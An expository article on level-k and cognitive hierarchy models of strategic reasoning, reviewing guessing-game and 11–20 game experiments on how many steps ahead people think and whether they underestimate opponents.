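# Level-k reasoning and the human failure to anticipate more sophisticated strategic agents

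## What does it mean to think a step ahead of another player?

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people choose in strategic situations, where the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, traditionally assumes that players predict one another correctly. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that people who meet a game for the first time often depart from this assumption in regular ways. Experimental economists developed level-k models in the 1990s to describe these departures. In these models, each player works through a small number of steps of the form "I think that you think" and believes that everyone else takes fewer. The closely related cognitive hierarchy model differs in what the player believes about those less thoughtful opponents.

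The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the idea in 1928, before the experiments, in a passage that *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) quotes at length. Sherlock Holmes, fleeing by train to Dover, expects his enemy Moriarty to overtake him there, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would have gone to that station; Holmes, foreseeing this, would have stayed on to Dover, and so on. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to readers in a newspaper competition who pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The reader whose picks are closest to the average preference of all the competitors wins. Keynes thought investors had reached "the third degree", where they anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and believed that some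 went further.

### The guessing game

Economists turned Keynes's competition into an experiment by replacing the faces with numbers. In the guessing game, also called the beauty contest, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100 without seeing what the others write. Whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, here two thirds, wins a prize, and players who tie share it. Nagel (1995) explains in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* that if the target were the average itself, as in the newspaper competition, every step of reasoning would lead to the same number, and an experimenter could not distinguish players who reason many steps ahead from those who reason only a few.

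If everyone writes 100, the average is 100 and the target is two thirds of that, or 66.7. The target can't be any higher, so any guess above 66.7 is dominated, meaning that it never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse. A player who rules out dominated guesses, and trusts the others to do the same, is left with guesses from 0 to 66.7. Two thirds of 66.7 is 44.4, so guesses above 44.4 can now be ruled out too. Further rounds lower the maximum to 29.6, 19.8 and 13.2. After n rounds the maximum is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, and zero is the only number that is never ruled out.

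Each further round of this argument requires one more layer of belief about the other players. A player only has to be rational herself to rule out numbers above 66.7. To rule out numbers above 44.4, she must also believe that the others are rational, and to rule out numbers above 29.6, she must believe that they believe this about one another. Reaching zero requires an infinite chain of such beliefs, which theorists call common knowledge of rationality.

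A player's best response is the choice that gives her the highest expected payoff, given what she believes the others will do. In a large group, a player who expects the others to average 50 should guess two thirds of that, or 33.3. In a small group, her own number shifts the average a little. With M players, a target fraction p, and an average of m among the others, the number that exactly hits the target is p(M − 1)m / (M − p). For groups of 15 to 18, the size Nagel used, that gives 32.6 or 32.7. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to make this correction, and the rest of the literature mostly omits it.

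A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the others. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described it as a list of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy earns the most that player can expect against the rest of the list. In the guessing game, the list on which everyone writes zero has this property, since a player who moves up alone moves away from the target. No other list has it, because the highest guess on any other list is above two thirds of the average, so the player who wrote it could improve her chances by going lower.

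Zero is nevertheless not a dominant strategy, which is a choice at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do. If one player writes zero and two others write 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who wrote 30 wins. The first player would have won with 25. With exactly two players, zero can never lose, because two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. A player who understands the rules then doesn't need to predict what her opponent will guess, but with three or more players she does.

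In a larger group, then, guessing zero is a good choice only if the others also guess zero. Against the people who played Nagel's two-thirds game, the best first guess was about 25. In *Strategic Thinking*, the economist Vincent Crawford (2024) concludes that rational people "won't (and shouldn't) guess 0", because they are seldom certain that the others are rational or that the others believe each other to be rational. He distinguishes this from situations where players have already played many similar games. Experienced players can gradually reach an equilibrium by reacting to past results, with hardly any strategic thought. Players new to a game can reach one only by thinking, and level-k models apply to these first encounters.

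### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models end the infinite chain of beliefs by giving it a starting point. A level-0 player does not think about the others and, in most applications, chooses at random, so level-0 guesses between 0 and 100 average 50. A level-1 player believes that all the others are at level 0, and her best response in a large group is to guess two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player believes that all the others are at level 1 and guesses two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2. A level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 9.9 at level 4 and falls below 1 at level 10. Everyone above level 0 is rational in the economist's sense, because she does the best she can given her beliefs, but those beliefs differ from the ones she would hold in equilibrium.

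The arithmetic resembles the repeated elimination of dominated guesses, but the reasoning is different. Elimination starts from 100 and removes a range of numbers each round, leaving many options after any finite number of rounds, whereas a chain of best responses starts from 50 and picks a single number at each step. Crawford points out that a hybrid of the two gives the same answers. A player who eliminates once, then best responds to a random choice from what remains, faces an expected average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, as a level-2 player does. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a guess in this game which route the player took. Schipper and Zhou add that nobody knows how level-k thinking relates to actual thought processes in the brain, and they would have preferred the name "level-k best response".

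Level 0 is the weakest part of the model. Crawford holds that level-0 players need not exist in the population and may be only the starting point for other people's thinking. Schipper and Zhou define level 0 purely as a belief held by level-1 players. The model doesn't explain that belief; the researcher supplies it, and the choice matters a great deal. Schipper and Zhou prove that in any finite game, every choice that survives all rounds of elimination counts as a level-1 choice under some starting belief. In the guessing game, even zero is a level-1 guess for someone who assumes everyone else will write zero. Assigning levels to players therefore means little unless the researcher fixes level 0 before looking at the data.

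In the guessing game, each higher level comes closer to equilibrium, but this is not true of games of pursuit. Crawford takes an example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, whose hero, Ash, can flee south, where the weather is mild, or north toward the Himalayas with winter coming. His pursuers must choose a direction without seeing which way he went. A level-1 Ash rides south for the climate. Level-2 pursuers expect this and also ride south. A level-3 Ash therefore goes north, as his mentor advises in the book, and escapes. But level-4 pursuers would also have gone north, and a level-5 Ash would have gone south.

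The choices keep cycling as the reasoning continues. In equilibrium, both sides would instead choose at random with carefully set odds. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts that Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the Holmes problem in 1944 and judged the detective "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Reasoning more levels ahead does not protect a player in such a game. A level-5 Ash chased by level-2 pursuers rides south and meets them there. Staying a step ahead means reasoning exactly one level further than the pursuers, so he needs to know where they stop.

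### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in the classic model is sure that every one of her opponents is at level 2, which is a strange thing to be sure of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players a more varied picture. In their model a level-k player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The proportions in the whole population follow a Poisson distribution:

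f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take k steps, and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The Poisson form follows if the ratio of each level's share to the share of the level below shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Camerer and colleagues find such a decline plausible because every further step puts more strain on working memory. A level-k player sees only the part of this distribution that lies below her, and scales it up until it adds to one. Her belief about the share of players at a lower level h is

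g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

Take an average of 1.5 steps, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting play in new games. The formula puts 22.3 percent of the population at level 0 and 33.5 percent at level 1. A level-2 player is aware of these two groups alone. Together they make up 55.8 percent of the population, so she scales them up to 40 percent and 60 percent of her opponents. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of 40, or about 26.7. The same steps give the guesses of the higher levels:

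| Level | Share of players (average of 1.5 steps) | Guess, classic level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the last column level off at about 22.3, two thirds of the average this population would produce, rather than falling to zero. A very deep thinker in the cognitive hierarchy model overlooks only the few people at her own level and above, so her picture of the crowd is nearly right. In the classic model, deeper thinking makes the picture less accurate. A level-5 player is certain that everyone else is at level 4, although only one person in twenty is. Camerer and colleagues consider this an advantage of the cognitive hierarchy model.

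Crawford is less convinced by the cognitive hierarchy model. A classic level-k player can work out her choice from the rules of the game alone, but a player in the cognitive hierarchy also needs to know τ, a fact about other people that she has no obvious way of learning before she plays. He also objects that an average of 1.5 steps implies that 22 percent of players choose at random, far more than researchers find when they estimate the share freely. Both sides agree that the two models fit experimental data about equally well.

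### The assumption that others are always lower

In both models, a player at level k gives no weight to the possibility that an opponent reasons at level k or above (in the notation of the cognitive hierarchy, g_k(h) = 0 for all h ≥ k). She therefore believes that she has thought further ahead than everyone else, however many steps she takes.

Camerer and colleagues assume that players overlook both those who think further ahead than they do and those who think equally far. They suggest that players overlook the first group because the brain has limits and does not always understand those limits, and the second because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill, as psychologists have found in many other settings.

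Assuming that players overlook others at their own level also simplifies the mathematics. Suppose a level-1 player knew that 40 percent of the others choose at random and that 60 percent reason just as she does. Her guess x would then have to satisfy x = 2/3 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6x), because the 60 percent would make the same guess. This gives 22.2, well below the usual level-1 guess of 33.3. To find it, she has to look for a guess that is still best when the 60 percent make it too, which is the kind of equilibrium reasoning the models were designed to avoid. Camerer and colleagues tried a version in which players recognize others at their own level, and it fit five data sets worse than the original. The comparison does not show whether players allow for anyone above them.

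The assumption is part of the definition of a level, not a finding about people. A researcher who fits either model to a set of guesses will conclude that every player underrates the others, because the model contains no other kind of player. The guesses alone don't establish this, because different beliefs can lead to the same guess. Someone who writes 22.2 in a large group presumably expects an average of about 33.3. She might think that everyone else is at level 1, or that half of the others will write 50 and the other half 16.7. In the second case, she believes that half of her opponents have reasoned further than she has.

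Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, trace the difficulty to an ambiguity in the term "level-k". It can refer to a cognitive bound, the largest number of steps a person can carry out, or to a belief that all the opponents are at lower levels, which leaves even a fully able person with no reason to think further. The usual models do not distinguish the two. One player may write 22.2 because she can manage only two steps, while another can reason all the way to zero but writes 22.2 because she expects everyone else to stop at 33.3. If both then learn that they are playing against game theorists, only the second can work out how much lower to go.

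## How many steps do people take?

Experimenters measure depth of reasoning by giving people an unfamiliar game and comparing their choices with those that level-1, level-2 and level-3 players would make. In most experiments, the typical choice reflects one or two steps of reasoning.

### First guesses and later rounds

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game with 166 players in total, seated far apart in a large classroom. The target was half the average guess in three sessions, two thirds in four and four thirds in three. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. After each round, the players saw all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard.

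Nobody in the one-half and two-thirds sessions opened with zero, and only 6 percent opened below 10. The average first guess was 27.1 when the target was half the average, 36.7 when it was two thirds and 60.1 when it was four thirds, so the players were responding to the fraction. Few players made dominated guesses; in the two-thirds sessions, 10 percent guessed above 67.

In the one-half game, a level-1 player would guess 25 and a level-2 player would guess 12.5. In the two-thirds game, they would guess 33.3 and 22.2. Nagel drew a band around each of these numbers, such as 30 to 37 and 20 to 25 in the two-thirds game. Almost half of the first guesses fell into the bands for levels 1 and 2, and few fell between them. Only 6 to 10 percent reflected three or more steps. In the one-half game, the level-2 band was the most popular, with nearly 30 percent of guesses. The best guess against those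 players, about 13.5, was also in this band.

The four-thirds game provides some evidence of how people chose their numbers. When the fraction is above one, no guesses are dominated, so players cannot reason by elimination. They can still work through best responses from a starting point of 50, which gives 66.7, then 88.9, then the maximum of 100. First guesses clustered around these numbers, although the statistical evidence was weaker than in the other two games. Nagel concluded that most players start from 50 and work through best responses, rather than starting from 100 and eliminating dominated guesses.

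With practice, guesses moved toward equilibrium. In the two-thirds sessions, the median guess started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. In the one-half sessions, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1, though only three of the 48 players wrote zero. In the four-thirds sessions, where everyone writing 100 is an equilibrium, 68 percent of players wrote 100 in the last round.

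After the first round, players' guesses fell because they could start from the previous average, a better starting point than 50, and not because they thought further ahead. If the last average was 30, a level-1 player in the two-thirds game guesses 20 and a level-2 player guesses 13.3. Measured from the previous average, two steps was the most common depth in every later round, and more than three steps remained rare except at the end of the one-half sessions.

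Nagel found that trial and error described the changes in players' guesses better than deeper reasoning did. A player whose last guess was too high usually went further below the previous round's average the next time, and a player whose guess was too low did the opposite. About 73 percent of the adjustments fitted this rule. A group can therefore come close to equilibrium while its members reason only a step or two beyond the previous round's result.

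### Larger and more expert crowds

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) ran guessing games with groups of three or seven players and multipliers from 0.7 to 1.3. In some games the guesses had to lie between 100 and 200, which reduces the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium. If the target is 1.3 times the average and nobody can guess below 100, the target is at least 130, so the first round of elimination rules out guesses below 130. A second round raises the minimum to 169, and a third raises it to the ceiling of 200, which is the equilibrium guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, report that these players rarely opened with the equilibrium guess, even though some of the games needed only three rounds.

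*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyzed versions of the game run as contests in the Financial Times, the Spanish newspaper Expansión and the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft. It compared the entries with guesses by undergraduates and game theorists. Some readers had up to two weeks to reply, while students in one laboratory experiment had five minutes. Guesses at levels 1, 2 and 3 were common in every group, but the equilibrium was a common choice only among the newspaper readers and the theorists.

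This comparison suggests that people who know the full argument are more willing to follow it to its conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Readers chose whether to enter and could think about the problem for days, so their entries don't show what they would guess on the spot. A guess of zero also doesn't prove that a theorist is good at predicting others, since it usually loses in a mixed group.

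### Sixteen games for two players

We can't tell from a single guess of 22 how a player arrived at it, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford had each person play 16 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback in between. In each game, a player had a lower limit of 100 or 300 for her guess, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. She earned more the closer her guess came to her own target times her partner's guess.

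Suppose a player has limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 0.7, and her partner has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 1.3. At level 1, she expects her partner to guess 600 on average, the middle of the partner's range, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2, she expects her partner to be at level 1 and guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273. At level 3, she guesses about 382. In equilibrium, she guesses 210 and her partner guesses 300. If she instead rules out her partner's dominated guesses, those above 650, and best responds to the middle of the remaining range, she guesses 332.5.

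These numbers are far apart, and they change from game to game. Someone who aims for the equilibrium but makes mistakes would land somewhere around 210 here. She would hit exactly 420 only by accident, and would be very unlikely to hit the exact level-1 number again in the next game.

Of the 88 students in the main sessions, 43 guessed exactly as one type would in at least seven of the 16 games, although they had between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from each time. Twenty of them matched level 1, twelve matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford infer that the 35 level-k players understood the games, were trying to earn as much as they could, and calculated correctly from a belief about their partners that was too simple.

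The researchers also recorded how players looked up information. The screen normally hid the limits and targets, and players could uncover them as often as they liked. A level-1 player needs her own target and her partner's limits. A level-2 player also needs her own limits and her partner's target, because she has to work out what a level-1 partner would do. The look-ups help identify how a person reasons even when her guesses contain errors.

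The other 45 students were harder to classify. A statistical model can assign each of them to the type that fits best, but even the best fit from a short list may be wrong. As a check, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each student's 16 guesses as an additional type and looked for clusters of students whose guesses resembled one another more than they resembled any type on the list. Such a cluster would have suggested a way of reasoning that they had overlooked. They found no sizable cluster, but the check cast doubt on many of the weaker classifications.

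| Type | Exact guesses in at least 7 games | Best fit to guesses | Guesses and look-ups, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 29 (33%) |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 14 (16%) |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 (1%) |
| Eliminates once, then best responds | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 10 (11%) |
| Best responds to how people actually play | 0 | 3 | 1 (1%) |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 33 (38%) |

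About half of the students fit level 1 or 2, including most of those with a recognizable pattern. More than a third did not reliably fit any type, and only one seems to have anticipated how the others would play.

The preparation may have influenced these results. The students first had to pass a test in which they calculated best responses for themselves and their partners. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, gave six such games to students at Ohio State University with shorter instructions and no such test. Far fewer of them made the exact level-k guesses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the longer preparation prompted some people to use level-k reasoning.

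### The 11–20 game and the average number of steps

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which level-k reasoning comes easily. In their 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, which makes 20 a natural choice for level 0. A level-1 player then asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17.

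No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by changing her request. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that give every request they use the same average payoff. A request for 20 always pays 20, and a request for 19 pays the same on average if the other player requests 20 five percent of the time, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15. Half of all requests should therefore be 15 or 16.

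In the original experiment, some 80 percent of requests were for 17 or more, which corresponds to at most three steps of reasoning, according to an early draft of *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* by Cooper, Fatas and colleagues. They repeated the game with 224 students at the University of Valencia, using amounts ten times as large and a relatively smaller bonus, and only 3 percent of requests reflected more than three steps. In both experiments, fewer people asked for the maximum than for the amount one step below it, so most players did think about the other person.

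Camerer and colleagues got their average of 1.5 steps by fitting the cognitive hierarchy model to many games. According to Georganas and colleagues, a single average for all the games fitted almost as well as a separate one for each. In guessing games, the estimates were higher for more educated groups and for simpler versions.

Other estimates are similarly low, though the exact figure depends on the games and the model. In ten games with three options per player, Stahl and Wilson (1994) classified roughly a quarter of people as level 1, half as level 2 and a quarter as equilibrium players. In the 20 games that Cooper and colleagues used, about 60 percent of choices were at level 1 and 14 percent at level 2, an average of 0.9 steps in a model that allows at most two.

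### Guesses that only look like reasoning

Some people who write 33 have not reasoned their way to it. In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) gave 60 students at New York University three minutes to guess two thirds of the average from an earlier game among eight other students. They could change their number at any time by clicking one of 100 buttons. The computer then picked one second of the three minutes at random, and only the number selected at that moment counted for the $10 prize, so students had an incentive to switch as soon as they thought of a better guess.

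Three students who all finished on 33 had made very different choices before that. Agranov and colleagues called a student naive if she was still choosing dominated numbers, here those above 64, after 40 seconds. The 46.7 percent of students who were naive switched numbers 51 times on average, compared with nine times for the others, and their choices averaged about 52. At the end of the three minutes, only about 10 percent of all students were above 64. A researcher who saw only the final guesses would have missed most of the naive students and counted some of them as level 1 or level 2.

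This finding weakens Crawford's objection that the cognitive hierarchy model has too many players choosing at random (22 percent). If Agranov and colleagues are right, that share may be too low. Inexperience may not be the only cause, since they cite another experiment in which a sizable share of highly ranked chess players failed to behave strategically in fairly simple games.

However, random guesses cannot explain the clusters in Nagel's data. In the two-thirds game, her bands for levels 1 and 2 cover 14 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. If half of the players had chosen at random, they would have placed only about 7 percent of all guesses in those bands, but almost half of all guesses were there. The experiment by Agranov and colleagues also supports the usual assumption about level 0, since the naive players' choices averaged close to 50. The remaining students lowered their numbers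 as they thought, as expected under level-k reasoning.

### Where the reasoning starts

A level-0 player's behavior is harder to specify when the options have labels. In a hide-and-seek game, one player hides something behind one of several options, labeled for example A, B, A and A, and the other has one chance to find it. If level-0 players chose at random, every option would be equally good for a level-1 player, and the model would make no prediction. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) assumed instead that level-0 players favor the options that stand out. Levels 0 to 4 then explained the choices well, but Georganas and colleagues note that the fit seems to depend on this assumption.

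Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) challenged this approach. A level-0 player does not think about her opponent, so the same labels should attract her whether the aim is to match the other player's choice or to avoid matching it. Cooper and colleagues summarize the result as showing that level-0 behavior depends on the strategic features of the game. If researchers have to pick a new level 0 for every game, the model loses most of its predictive power.

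In games where players choose among labelled options, many people may not take even one step. Wolff (2021), in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, found that people chose in much the same way across different games, and that their choices closely resembled the ones people make when they bet on an option in a lottery, where there is no opponent to outwit. Wolff found no evidence that players were best responding to these habits in others.

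The objection is weaker when the options are numbers. Nagel's clusters fit a starting point of 50 for three different fractions, so she did not need a new level 0 for each game. Cooper and colleagues' model fit the data better when level-0 players could favor safe or cooperative choices, but the main conclusions hardly changed.

Level-k predictions can also fail in number-guessing games. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) rewarded players for matching a fraction of the others' average and for estimating an unknown quantity. Each player received two clues about that quantity. When everyone saw the same clues and matching mattered most, many players followed level-k predictions, and they stayed at their level or moved up in later rounds. When one of the clues was private, very few players followed the predictions.

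### One person in several games

If depth of reasoning is a stable trait, a person's level in one game should help predict her level in the next. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played four "undercutting games" and the six guessing games. In the simplest undercutting game, two players each name a number from 1 to 7. A 4 beats every higher number, while 3 beats only 4, 2 beats only 3, and 1 beats only 2. The winner takes $10 from the loser. A level-1 player names 4, a level-2 player names 3, and a level-3 player names 2.

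The students' levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all stable across the guessing games, where even the ranking of students by depth of reasoning changed from game to game. Scores on tests of general intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions mostly did not predict a student's level. Cooper and colleagues report that only 27 percent of the students had the same estimated level in both families of games.

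Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that each player had a dominant strategy and no longer needed to predict her partner's guess. The guesses hardly changed, and very few people chose the dominant strategy. This suggests that many of the students had not been working out best responses in the original game either. Georganas and colleagues see level-k reasoning as one of several rules of thumb, which some games prompt people to use and others do not.

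Cooper and colleagues looked for switching within groups of nearly identical games. One group consisted of versions of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount between 110 and 200. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player has her own bonus and penalty, set at either 20 or 80, and both players know all these amounts.

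A level-1 player expects her opponent to choose at random, so she should respond to her own setting and ignore his. A level-2 player expects her opponent to be level-1 and respond only to his own setting, so she should claim ten less than she expects him to claim, whatever her own setting is. Anyone with a fixed level above zero should therefore react to changes in one setting but not in the other. In each of three groups of games, only about a fifth of the students came close to this pattern, and only one of the 224 did so in all three groups.

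If a researcher identified everyone's level correctly 90 percent of the time, errors alone would make 41 percent of consistent people appear to change level at least once across five groups of games. Cooper and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows for errors, and it classified 89 percent of the students as switching levels. In this model, 43 percent drew a new level for every game, and 46 percent drew a new one only when they moved to a different group of games.

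The causes of the switching are less certain. The early draft treats depth of reasoning as partly random, like many other choices. In the published version, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) conclude that neither confusion, random choice nor changing beliefs about others can easily explain it. They propose a model in which players dislike uncertainty about the odds they face.

Earlier evidence had seemed more favorable to fixed levels. Stahl and Wilson (1995) classified 35 of 48 people as stable across two sets of games. Georganas and colleagues point out that this test was lenient, because a person counted as stable if her play in the second set implied at least a 15 percent chance that she had the same level as in the first.

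Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, offer a different defense. They argue that levels appear unstable because people expect different things of their opponents in different games. To hold these expectations fixed, they had participants play two dissimilar families of games against computer players described to them as fully rational. About 38 percent of participants showed the same level in both families, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. When the opposing choices came from people, the share did not differ significantly from chance. Expectations seem to explain part of the instability, but most participants changed level even when the opponent was always the same.

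A group's overall distribution of choices can be predictable even when individual choices are not. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four groups of games, and it predicted the distribution in the fifth well. This is possible because the mixture of levels can stay the same while individuals change levels. Such predictions work best among similar games, since Georganas and colleagues found that the mixture itself shifted considerably between their guessing games. It is reasonable to expect that most people new to a game will think only a few steps ahead, but there is much less reason to expect someone who reasons at level 2 in one game to do so in the next.

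## Do people underestimate others, or run out of steps themselves?

A player may stop at a low level because she cannot reason further or because she expects others not to, and only the second reason involves underestimating them. A student who guesses 33 in the two-thirds guessing game because she cannot see the next step may have no opinion about people who reason further, since she hasn't worked out what they would do.

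If a player can manage b steps and expects her opponent to take m, she plays at level

k = min(b, m + 1).

A player who can do five steps of reasoning but expects her opponent to do only two will play at level 3. A player who can do only three steps will also play at level 3, even if she thinks her opponent is far cleverer.

To tell a player who underestimates others from one who has run out of steps, a researcher has to change either the opponent or the player's understanding of the game and hold the other fixed. If both players learn that they face a stronger opponent, only the one who underestimates others should reason further. If both get a lesson in the game while the opponent stays the same, only the one who had run out of steps should change her choice. Weaker opponents are less informative because either player can respond to them by taking fewer steps.

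### Classmates, graduate students and computers

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, varied the opponents in the two-thirds game. At New York University, 91 undergraduates played against classmates in groups of eight. Another 99 each faced seven economics graduate students, described to them as trained in such games, who had already played among themselves. Another 85 each faced seven computers that chose numbers from 0 to 100 at random, with every number equally likely. Anyone who can take one step of reasoning should guess about 32 against the computers, or 33 if they forget that their own number counts toward the average.

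The median guess was 27 against the graduate students and 33 against classmates. The share of guesses at level 2 or above was 35 percent against graduates and 26 percent against classmates. Most of the difference came from guesses below 1, which 10 percent of students made against graduates and nobody made against classmates. These students, at least, could reason much further than people usually do among their peers.

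Only 49 percent of the students who played against the computers guessed between 30 and 37. The rest missed the best response even though they knew exactly how the computers would choose, so a low opinion of other people cannot explain their guesses.

Agranov and colleagues then asked 54 students at the University of British Columbia for eight guesses each, one for every possible mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduates. About 43 percent of the students lowered their guesses, or at least never raised them, as graduates replaced computers. This group's average guess fell steadily from 34.3 to 16.2. Another 44 percent made guesses that rose and fell without any pattern and averaged about 45 throughout. Most of the others gave the same number every time.

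The steady decline shows that four in ten students could take more than one step and adjusted to their opponents. It doesn't show that they hold back against classmates, because this version had no group of classmates. Against random computers, one step is the right response for even the most able student. It is also unclear how well the students judged the graduates. Agranov and colleagues infer that the students expected the graduates to guess 14.8 on average, and consider this belief mistaken. But a guess of 16.2 against seven graduates is the best response to an average of about 25.

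### Weighing the cost of another step

A person's bound may itself depend on how much she has to gain by thinking. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model reasoning as a comparison of costs and benefits. Step k has a cost c(k), which depends on the person's ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs of the game. She stops at the first step k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

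Suppose a player's first five steps of reasoning take 2, 6, 15, 40 and 90 units of effort, and each step is worth 20 units to her. She stops after three. If higher stakes raise the value of each step to 80, she takes a fourth. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

She then considers where her opponent will stop, given his ability and his stakes. If reasoning seems harder for him than for her, she works out his stopping point and goes one step beyond it. If it seems easier for him, she cannot work through all his steps, so she plays at her own bound.

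Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a version of the 11–20 game, in which players request an amount and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. In the original game, the best response to 11 is 20, so the chain of reasoning starts again. They added a bonus of 10 tokens for equal requests, which makes 11 the best response to itself. Each request from 19 down to 12 then corresponds to a specific number of steps, and 11 corresponds to nine or more.

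The players were 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In some sessions the researchers divided them into humanities students and students of mathematics and sciences. In the others they divided them by their scores on a short test of strategic reasoning. Each player knew her own group and her opponent's. The bonus for undercutting was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, and each token was worth five euro cents.

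Students in both groups asked for less against opponents from the science or high-scoring group than against the rest, and they also asked for less when the bonus was 80. Depth of reasoning therefore depended on both the opponent and the stakes, as the model predicts.

Another comparison concerned students' beliefs about their opponents' beliefs. The researchers sometimes told a science student that she would play against the number a humanities student had picked when playing another humanities student. Science students reasoned less far in this case than against a humanities student who knew he was facing a scientist, apparently because they expected him to think harder against a stronger opponent. Humanities students facing scientists made no such distinction. This fits the model, since a person who has already reached her bound cannot respond to an opponent who reasons even further.

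### Teaching the game without changing the opponent

These treatments changed beliefs and incentives together, so they did not show how often the bound limited people's play. Alaoui and Penta (2017) addressed this in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* with what they call the tutorial method. They recorded how 80 of the students played, then explained the chain of best responses down to 11 without revealing anything about how people choose. The students then played again, against opponents who had not had the lesson. A student who had requested 18 because she expected her opponent to request 19 had no reason to change. If she went lower, the lesson must have taught her some reasoning she had not done on her own.

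Each unit in this game represents one step of reasoning. Students in the science or high-scoring group lowered their choices by 0.71 on average against their own group, but barely changed them against the other. Those in the humanities or low-scoring group lowered theirs by 0.85 against their own group and by 1.92 against the stronger one. Limited understanding had therefore held the weaker group back by almost two steps against opponents it regarded as superior. Anyone who assumed that these students could reason as far as they liked would have taken their earlier choices as a sign that they underestimated their opponents.

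A second experiment, with 60 students and no group labels, gave a different result. After the same kind of lesson, their requests against untaught opponents hardly changed. Alaoui and Penta conclude that people who know nothing specific about an opponent tend to assume they have thought further than the opponent has. This is some of the best evidence for that tendency. However, all 60 students came from the middle half of the scores on a reasoning test, and a small effect could go undetected in a group of this size.

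Practice could also explain the changes in the first experiment, since students had already played the earlier rounds when they reached the later ones. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment in which guesses fell over repeated rounds even though players never saw the results. But the students without labels also had practice, and their requests did not fall in the same way.

The researchers also varied a student's own stakes separately from her opponent's. In one treatment, she could earn the bonus of 80 by undercutting an opponent whose number came from a game in which both players had a bonus of 20. Requests fell slightly (p = 0.054). When the opponent's bonus also rose to 80, requests fell by a further 0.55. The students seem to have expected others to think harder when more was at stake, so they were not assigning everyone else a fixed low level.

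The effect of a person's own stakes is harder to interpret. Asking for 17 instead of 19 gives up two tokens for certain. With a bonus of 20, this is worthwhile only if the other player is about 10 percentage points more likely to request 18 than 20. With a bonus of 80, a difference of 2.5 points is enough. A student who is unsure what her opponent will do could therefore choose a lower number without thinking any further ahead.

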